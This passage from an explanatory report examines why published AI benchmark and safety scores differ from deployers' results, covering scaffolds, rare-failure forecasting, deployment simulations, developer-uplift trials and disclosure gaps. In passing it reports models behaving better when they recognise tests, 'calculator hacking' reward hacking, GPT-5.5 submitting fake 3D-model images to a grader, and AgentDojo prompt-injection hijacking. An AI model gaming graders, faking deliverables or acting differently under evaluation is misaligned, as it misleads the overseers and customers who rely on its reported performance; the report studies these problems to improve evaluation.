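Much of the 7.3-point loss therefore comes from a scaffold that dropped part of the question, and is not evidence that the models had become more biased. The loss still matters to deployers, because a company that divides a customer's request among several calls can lose an important condition in the same way. A simple remedy may be to include the original question in each call. In a small comparison on 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold, but 4 points with one from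 LangChain, a software library for building agents, which also gave its workers the original question.

### Multiple choice, open questions and flattery

The format of a question can affect a score as much as the scaffold does. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 4.8 higher on BBQ. On MMLU, which tests knowledge, they were 9.2 points lower. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and another model graded the open-ended ones, so the difference in grading may explain part of each gap.

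The format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 resisted flattery most often in the multiple-choice version, at 57.1% compared with 42.1% for Opus 4.6. In the open-ended version, Opus 4.6 led by 75.0% to 60.0%. Chatbot users rarely give the model a list of answers, so the open-ended comparison is probably closer to what a deployer would see, if the judge was accurate.

Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score because large changes in individual models' scores cancelled out. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user. The last two columns split the map-reduce answers by whether the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions.

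| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | User's views not mentioned | User's views mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | 46.0% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | 34.8% | 27.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 12.4% |

Opus became 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 became 18.8 points better. Opus included the user's views in its sub-questions for half of the items, and Llama 4 did so for a quarter. One plausible explanation is that Llama 4's workers often had no user view to agree with, while Opus more often repeated the view to its workers. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the items where the views carried over may have been harder, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

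He acknowledges other limits. His scaffolds were simple, and the ReAct version had no web access and used a tool in only about a quarter of its runs. Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested. Excluding Opus's results reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points. An earlier version of the study identified refusals by keyword, which would have created, reversed or overstated four of five secondary findings. The study didn't test dangerous capabilities or deliberate deception.

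The results therefore don't support a general correction, such as subtracting seven points from any safety score. As with capability scores, a deployer needs to test the model in the scaffold it will use. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation across all the answers, but that doesn't rule out large effects on individual models, one of which got 16.8 points worse.

### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

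Some failures are serious enough that even a very low rate matters. Suppose a deployer runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^1000. This is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the deployer can rule out only rates above 0.3%. In general,

highest plausible rate after n tests without a failure ≈ 3/n.

A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but to rule out a rate above one in a million, the deployer would need about three million tests without a failure. The risk per task is higher when an agent calls the model many times. At 0.3% per call, about 26% of tasks with 100 calls would include at least one failure, if the failures are independent.

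The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Safety testers often choose difficult prompts, which may make the measured rate higher than the real one, but users may do things no tester thought of.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to cause a failure. A query that produces a safe answer in the test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous one. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an evaluator with access to those probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence without generating millions of answers.

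1. Take a sample of queries and find the probability p that each one produces the harmful output.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = b − cψ.
4. Extend the line. The riskiest of n queries should score about (ln n + b)/c, which converts back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also includes the Gumbel distribution for the best of many trials. In an invented example, the riskiest 1% of queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and on this line it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest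 of 100,000 about 1 in 60. An evaluator who tested 1,000 queries would have seen no probability higher than 1 in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest.

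A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one specific sentence, although many other sentences could convey the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful content. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

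The more serious limitation is the assumption that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Unlike real attackers, the simulated ones did not learn from their failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of worst-case risk on unseen queries, but it split one set of 7,725 queries into 30% for testing and 70% for "deployment". The deployment set was therefore only 2.3 times as large as the test set and contained the same kinds of question.

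### Predicted and observed rates after release

Developers can check such forecasts against what happens once people use the model. OpenAI published one such comparison, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies. After release, the researchers repeated the count on the new model's real conversations.

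The simulated conversations avoid a weakness of ordinary safety tests, which models often recognise as tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will get a higher safety score than its behaviour in deployment would justify. In the simulated conversations, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use.

Across three releases, most of the simulation's predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate, and predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are so much more common than others that even rough predictions would put them in nearly the right order, so a high correlation is limited evidence of accuracy. A fairer test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that rates will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this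 assumption on 11 of the 20 categories, but it was not more accurate overall.

The simulation was more useful when behaviour did change. In 8 of the 11 categories whose rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it was more accurate than assuming no change. On categories of forbidden content, it correctly predicted the direction of such changes in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, was correct in 7 of 13.

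The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model). It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that didn't respond as they would in ChatGPT. They estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

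Before release, the researchers also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at a rate above about 0.003%, roughly the lowest rate they could detect. The 3/n rule gives the same limit for 100,000 tests without a failure. At that rate, a billion replies would still contain 30,000 failures. The sample left out business accounts, the API and coding agents, so a company can't assume that the predicted rates apply to its own product.

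Outsiders can attempt something similar with public conversations. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that 95% of predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of chats, were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a new model is twice as bad as the last.

Simulating one reply at a time may also miss problems that build up over a long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and gave to a limited group of its staff. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, the company wrote new tests based on those failures and began monitoring whole runs.

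### Why a capability score is a lower bound

In the notation used for the shortfall, a risk assessor wants to know the highest S(C, T) over all conditions C that a likely attacker can obtain. If the attacker can obtain the tester's conditions, this maximum is at least the tester's score, apart from noise, and may be much higher. A successful test shows that the model can do the task, but a model may fail only because the tester used too few tokens or the wrong tools.

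AISI treats a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising when the test stops. In its set of short hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. A curve that has levelled off, as on HealthBench, is more reassuring, although a different scaffold could make it rise again. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking when additional tokens stop helping models solve new tasks. That budget may not stay valid for long, because an attack that costs too much today becomes affordable as token prices fall.

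The bound applies to test performance, which may differ from the harm someone could do. A real network has defenders who may notice an attack, and a benchmark may leave them out. Developers also reduce the risk by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by adding filters. But a model that usually refuses a request may comply on a later attempt, so a refusal rate based on single attempts can overstate the protection against a persistent user.

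### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation on difficult problems (9to5Google, 2026). Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* lists scores of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Google AI Ultra subscribers could use the new version immediately, but Google published no risk report with it. Six months earlier, Google had released the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) for the previous generation. According to The Decoder, that card described a safety review under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for testing severe risks.

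Mowshowitz recounts the argument that followed in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, asked whether he had missed the report. He objected that companies are criticized when they disclose risks but escape criticism when they publish nothing. Google replied that the upgrade did not trigger its framework's requirements, but that it had done extra safety tests and would share them.

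Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a post that month that the critics were missing the point. He wrote that a model's ability now depends on how much computation it uses, and that most companies wrote their safety frameworks around 2023, before this mattered much. In his view, anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more computation could already go far beyond Deep Think. He proposed testing the underlying model with a large budget from the start, for example by asking what it could do with $1,000 of computation and a very good scaffold. If companies did that, he argued, releasing Deep Think would change little except to make a good scaffold available to casual users. Brown made the same case later in the year in a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, where he called for curves of performance against computation in place of single scores.

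Mowshowitz replied that Google should have done more testing whether or not Brown was right. If outsiders could build an equivalent scaffold, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one at release, and other companies should do the same with their models. If they couldn't, Deep Think was a new capability and needed its own tests. He added that working out how to spend $1,000 usefully is a large part of the difficulty. A product that automates this gives a malicious user something they didn't have before, even if an expert could have built it.

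Brown's argument assumed that Deep Think was Gemini 3 Pro with more computation. It actually ran on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released slightly later. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's score. At least 38 points of the improvement therefore came with the new model, and Deep Think added 7.5. Outsiders could not have built the same system until Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. Some might have matched Deep Think's scores by spending enough on Gemini 3 Pro, but nobody in the exchange showed this.

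Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) then supplied some of the missing results. Google had fully evaluated the model, mostly in Deep Think mode, and concluded that it had not reached any of Google's "critical capability levels", the points at which the company considers a severe risk to be present. The model had passed a lower alert threshold for cybersecurity, as Gemini 3 Pro had. In that area, Deep Think did considerably worse once Google accounted for the cost of computation, and showed no greater capability even with a lot of computation.

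That result is evidence against a simple version of Brown's argument, since more computation in one form didn't make the model a better hacker. It doesn't contradict AISI's finding that longer runs solve more hacking tasks. Deep Think may use its extra computation for reasoning, while an agent with a larger token limit can try more commands and see the results. The card gives no token limits or curves for the cybersecurity tests, so readers can't tell whether performance had levelled off or what a different scaffold would have achieved.

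Despite their dispute, Brown and Mowshowitz both want developers to test a model with a strong scaffold and a large budget before its first release. If a developer does this and publishes the budget, a later mode that stays within that budget may need only a short check. The February upgrade would still not have qualified for the short check, because it also changed the model.

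## Measuring what a deployer obtains

A deployer can measure the five parts of the shortfall with the following procedure, which keeps the same tasks until the last step.

1. List the reporter's conditions beside its own, and settle the tasks and the order of the changes before seeing any results.
2. Run the reported set-up again.
3. Cut the effort, tokens and attempts to what it is willing to pay for.
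4. Swap in its own prompt, tools and scaffold.
5. Switch to the model version, provider and safety filters that its product will use.
6. Replace the benchmark with a sample of its own work, and grade the results by the standard it applies to people.

At every step, the deployer should save each task's score, the cost, and whether each failure was a wrong answer, a refusal or a timeout. One rerun isn't enough on a small benchmark. Epoch AI says that evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs of a test such as GPQA-Diamond.

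All the numbers in the following example are invented. A developer reports 80%, and the deployer ends up with 52%.

| Step | Score afterwards | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 80% | |
| Selection (a fresh run) | 77% | 3 points |
| Budget | 70% | 7 points |
| Scaffold | 63% | 7 points |
| Model served | 61% | 2 points |
| Task mix | 52% | 9 points |

The 3 points that disappear in the fresh run were luck, so the deployer can't recover them. It may recover some of the 14 points lost to budget and scaffold by paying more or improving its software. This split is not exact, because a prompt tuned on these questions loses its advantage only when the deployer changes the scaffold or the tasks. The drops measured at those steps include that loss, so they overstate the effect of the changes themselves.

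### When two changes overlap

The deployer could also have changed the scaffold before the budget. Suppose changing the scaffold then lowers the score by 10 points and changing the budget lowers it by another 4. The score falls from 77% to 63% in either order, as the four combinations show.

| | Reporter's scaffold | Deployer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter's budget | 77% | 67% |
| Deployer's budget | 70% | 63% |

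The smaller token budget alone lowers the score by 7 points, and the new scaffold alone lowers it by 10. Together they lower it by 14 points rather than 17, because some tasks need a long run and fail if either the tokens run out or the scaffold stops early. When the changes are made one at a time, the drop measured for the first includes this 3-point overlap.

One solution is to average each condition's contribution over the two orders. The scaffold's share is then (7 + 10)/2 = 8.5 points and the budget's is (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5, which still add up to 14. Economists call the average over every possible order the Shapley value. Calculating it takes more runs than using a single order, since three conditions have eight combinations and four have sixteen.

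The averages describe the loss fairly, but a deployer deciding what to pay for should use the gains it would get from each change alone. Starting from 63%, restoring the reporter's budget gains 4 points, and restoring the scaffold gains 7.

### How many tasks the comparison needs

Running the same tasks before and after a change avoids comparing an easier set with a harder one. Suppose a deployer runs 625 tasks both times and 125 change outcome, 78 from success to failure and 47 from failure to success. The score then falls by 31 tasks, or about 5 percentage points.

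If the change had no real effect, each of the 125 tasks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The difference between gains and losses would have a standard deviation of √125 ≈ 11.2 tasks. A fall of 31 is 2.8 times that, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time (McNemar's test).

To plan a comparison, let u be the share of tasks that change outcome and d the true difference in scores. The number of tasks needed is about

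n = [1.96√u + 0.84√(u − d²)]² / d².

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so a change with no effect will look real 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. With u = 0.2 and d = 0.05, the formula gives about 625 tasks. If the deployer used different tasks for each condition, it would need about 1,370 per condition to tell 70% from 65%.

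Smaller differences take more tasks to detect. If a fifth of the tasks change outcome, detecting a 7-point loss takes about 320 tasks, a 3-point loss about 1,740, and a 2-point loss about 3,900. With 625 tasks, the deployer in the example could measure the budget and scaffold steps, but the 95% interval on its 2-point loss for the served model would run from a 1.5-point gain to a 5.5-point loss. Many public benchmarks have fewer tasks than this. Under the same assumption, the smallest difference an evaluator can reliably detect is about 9 points on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions and 15 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks.

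Attempting each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed if many outcomes change only because the model's answers are random. If that randomness accounts for half of the variation, five attempts per task reduce the number of tasks from 625 to about 375. But the number of runs under each condition rises from 625 to about 1,900, so repeated attempts make sense when tasks are harder to find than the money for extra runs.

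Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares results on the same tasks for the model-served step. Mercor, which sells data and tests to AI developers, ran Claude Fable 5 on 480 professional tasks before the model was suspended and again after it returned with a new safety classifier. The model solved 246 tasks before and 243 after. If a fifth of the tasks changed outcome, a test of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, so it could have missed a loss of 2 or 3 points. On debugging tasks that used records from running software, the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. A company that does this kind of debugging would have learned little from the overall result on the professional tasks.

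In the last step, scores can no longer be paired by task, because the deployer's own tasks differ from the benchmark's. With 625 benchmark tasks and 100 of the deployer's own, the 95% interval for the 9-point gap in the example runs from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 19.5. The deployer still knows its own score to within about 10 points, which may be enough to decide whether to use the model at all.

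The marking scheme matters as much as the number of tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% on the marking rubric. Hong later found that no model met the standard for an employee, so the score doesn't mean that they could do 65% of the jobs. A deployer should decide in advance whether to count partial progress or only finished work.

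### When the reporter's conditions are unknown

Many deployers can't take the first step because they don't know how the reporter ran the test. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, gathered more than 200,000 published results from 31 evaluation formats. On average across formats, only 23% of results included the temperature, and only 23% included the token limit.

Even good records may not be enough to reproduce a reported score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project that releases its results question by question. On one benchmark, the same procedure selected different examples because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, HELM's recorded answers from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced text that scored slightly higher. On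 a third, about 92% of the scores matched, and ordinary randomness could explain the rest. Without details of how the original testers served the models, Batzner and colleagues could not always determine why scores differed.

A deployer in this position can start from an independent run with documented conditions. If that run scores 72% where the developer reported 80%, the 8-point gap combines the effects of selection and every undisclosed condition. The deployer should leave that gap as one unexplained item and measure the remaining steps from 72%. The deployer should also check what the independent tester left out. Epoch AI excludes 16 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and says that models had already solved 11 of them in earlier runs.

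A deployer can also try several plausible set-ups and report the range of scores. If the published score is 80% and these set-ups score between 70% and 78%, the published score probably depended on something else, such as a larger budget or a lucky run. The deployer shouldn't keep adjusting the set-up until it reaches 80%, because picking the set-up by its score can inflate the result, and two wrong settings can produce a match if their errors cancel out.

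A buyer will often find it more useful to ignore the published score and test changes to its own setup. It can double the token limit, try a public scaffold and measure how much each change improves results. These tests won't explain the published score, but they will show which improvements are worth their cost.

### Developers working with and without AI

Benchmark runs can't show what happens when people use a model in their jobs. In studies of real work, researchers observe the results users get and try to infer what was lost relative to the reported scores, much as finance researchers do with mutual fund returns.

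The best-known study is METR's randomised trial from early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes its abstract. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), although the developers had expected AI to make them faster.

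The result surprised METR partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. But that benchmark measures how often a model succeeds alone, whereas the trial measured how long developers took with a model's help. The developers wrote their own prompts, decided when to give up on the model and checked its work in code they knew well. METR did not run the trial's tasks under the conditions used for the published scores, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 19% slowdown came from elicitation, the tasks or the time spent checking.

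One trial with 16 people is also a weak basis for predicting the next. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the trial, assuming that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, a repeat could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even with the same AI. The estimated probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%.

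METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. The experiment therefore lacked many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

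In its newest design, METR avoids asking anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison is closer to a controlled change of model, but it covers a single task, and people may work differently with a stronger model. It also can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

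Self-reports are cheaper to collect and much more favourable. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median worker said that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that effect. It also warns that people take on different tasks once they have AI, so the gains on old tasks, on new tasks and in value can differ. For example, if AI cuts the time needed to make a chart from two hours to five minutes, someone might start making ten charts a week. They now make charts 24 times faster, but if nine of the ten weren't needed, the gain in value is small.

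### Code that passes the tests

METR has also measured how often a benchmark's criteria for success match a user's. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 tasks from two open-source projects that had featured in the randomised trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple ReAct scaffold, passed the tests written by the projects' own developers 38% of the time (±19 points). METR then reviewed 15 of the model's solutions by hand and found none that a project could accept without more work.

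Four of the 15 solutions had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a solution that had passed, and 42 minutes across all 15. The original developers had needed an average of 78 minutes per task. On these rough figures, a model with a strict score of zero could still save about half an hour per task, minus the time spent giving it instructions and reading its code. The strict score doesn't reflect this possible saving, and the 38% would mislead a manager who planned to accept the model's code unread.

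The larger follow-up is METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes meant to fix problems in SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know who had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

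METR used that 68% to correct for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. If they would merge 34% of a model's changes, for example, its corrected score is 34/68 = 50%. The automated scores were 34.9 points higher than the maintainers' before this correction and 24.2 points higher after it (standard error 2.7). The correction assumes that maintainers are as likely to turn down a good change from an AI as from a person. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human changes, which were already part of their projects.

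In this study, both scores came from the same model, scaffold and submitted code. Only the standard for success changed, so all 24 points come from the task-mix step, not from a smaller budget or a worse scaffold. Better elicitation might still reduce the gap. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a change after a review, and METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the style complaints.

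The gap also differs between models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the automated tests on nearly the same number of problems, 61 and 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. A deployer choosing by test scores alone would have seen little difference between them. All of these models are at least a year old, and METR notes that newer ones might do better.

### The Remote Labor Index

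The Remote Labor Index applies a customer's standard to work outside programming as well. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. In total, the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. People compare each AI result with the professional's version, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

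| Date | Best system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure is from Anthropic's launch announcement, which lists about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The increase since 2025 is far too large to be noise, and shows that AI agents can now complete many jobs they would have failed a year ago. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

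The Center for AI Safety, which created the index with the company Scale AI, also improved the scaffold for the July tests. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the models worked in Claude Code and Codex, with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each result like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) adds that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models had a limit of $50. The higher limit reflected Fable 5's higher price per token, so it may not have bought more computation, but it still matters to a customer who has only $50 to spend on a project.

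Export controls interrupted the Fable 5 test after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well above Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. Opus 4.8 completed about 20 projects and GPT-5.5 about 15 (6.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The July tests also give deployers reason to be cautious about having another model grade their own tasks. According to 新智元, an automated judge that the researchers had calibrated on older models gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score and Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times, though it ranked the models roughly correctly. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model itself. Deployers also cannot assume that the models will succeed on their shorter jobs, since success on the index did not decline with the time a professional had needed.

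To separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's, a tester would have to run a 2025 model with the July tools and reviewer, or Fable 5.2 with the 2025 set-up. Similarly, if a freelance agency tried Fable 5.2 and got 25% instead of 41.3%, it would need to run the index's projects in its own set-up to tell whether its scaffold or its clients' work caused the lower score.

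## Disclosure of test conditions in AI and in finance

A deployer can repeat a published test only if it knows how the reporter ran it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked how often published results include this information. They examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, as of June 2026, taken mainly from a database built by Batzner and colleagues. Of the 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting.

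### What counts as missing

For ordinary benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues looked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For tests of agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

| Setting | Share of results without it |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Maximum tokens | 95.6% |
| Evaluation plan (agent tests only) | 100% |
| Limits on the run (agent tests only) | 100% |

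In 180 cases, a developer and an outside tester both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outside testers' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' records included none.

A setting can be missing from the database and still be public. Programs copied many of the records from leaderboards, and these programs can miss a setting that the developer put in a footnote or a separate document. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, included the token limit and sampling settings for Humanity's Last Exam. The figure of zero therefore suggests only that developers rarely put their settings next to the score in a form that a program can read, so a buyer comparing twenty models would have to search for them by hand.

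The disclosure rate also depends on how results are counted. Batzner and colleagues averaged over 31 evaluation formats and found that 23% of results reported the temperature. Reuel and colleagues counted individual results and found that only 6% did. The rates most likely differ because a few large leaderboards that record very little detail supply most of the results.

Failing to report the temperature is usually a smaller problem than failing to report the agent budget. A deployer can use a default temperature, and varying it made no significant difference in Epoch AI's runs on GPQA-Diamond. Token budgets have no common default, and raising one can add more than ten points to a score. The 96.5% figure includes both minor and serious omissions, and the two rows at 100% are the most worrying.

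### Results with nothing to compare them to

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. Most of these single reports came from leaderboards and other outsiders. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, the highest share of any category, and for 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

Reuel and colleagues found that when two organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 cases (52%). They also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all pairs with more than one reporter. Both figures can be correct if most of those pairs have no shared measure on which to compare scores.

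Some of the disagreement is noise, because the 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark. If two testers each run a model once on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, chance alone could put their scores more than 5 points apart up to a quarter of the time. Other gaps are too large to be noise, such as the scores from 84.7% to 98.9% that three organisations reported for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In an older example from Batzner and colleagues, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU because the testers had used different evaluation software.

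It can also be difficult to tell which model was tested. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one organisation reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and another reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the 41-point gap may be due more to a difference in model size than to different test conditions.

Publishing a test's code is not always enough to let others reconstruct a reported score. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, tried to reconstruct published results from 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-to-run tests. They succeeded for only 14, because the other 110 lacked some of the evidence, such as the models' original answers or the decisions of the model that graded them. Someone could run many of these tests today, but the new answers wouldn't show how the old score came about.

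Even a reader who has the original answers needs to know the rule for counting them. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. Under the published rule, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. Under another documented rule, which accounts for how useful the agent was, the figures were 32.0% and 19.7%, so the order reversed without any change in the models' behaviour. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under both rules. Qin and Tong regard the second rule as disputed, but a deployer choosing between Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini would need to know which rule a report used.

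### Academic papers on older models

A developer's benchmark table can lead a buyer to expect too much. Academic papers can have the opposite effect, because many test models well behind the best available and then draw conclusions about "AI". Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far behind the tested models were. From 112,303 papers that matched their search terms, they selected 18,574 that tested language models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education.

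They measured the distance with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper,

gap = ECI of the best public model at the time of the test − ECI of the best model in the paper.

The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It grew by about 4 points with each year of publication.

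This calculation needs the date of the test, which only 18.4% of the papers with readable full texts reported. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The size of the gap depends heavily on this assumption.

| Test date | Median gap, ECI points |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the publication date | 14.84 |
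| Assumed to be 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| Assumed to be 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 |

The last two figures are close, which would make sense if researchers typically finish testing about a year before publication. Many of them would then have chosen a fairly good model, with better ones released while they wrote and waited for reviews. But papers that state a date may be more careful than the rest, and they come from a different mix of fields. In medicine, 28% of papers included the date, compared with 5% in coding. The evidence can't separate these explanations.

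Someone reading a new paper, unlike someone judging its authors, mainly wants to know how far the tested model is behind what they can buy today. The first row of the table is the best guide to that, whatever caused the delay.

The papers documented their test settings no better than the results that Reuel and colleagues examined did. Of 524 full texts on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to them. Just over 1% of papers disclosed every setting that applied to their model, although the share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

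These figures also have limits. A DeepSeek model extracted the information, and people checked only a sample of its work. Gringras and Salahshoor had full texts for about a quarter of the papers. Their search probably found about 60% of the relevant papers on the two topics where they checked its coverage. They also compare each paper with the best public model at any price, while many deployers use cheaper models. They planned a comparison with affordable models but did not make it because they lacked past prices.

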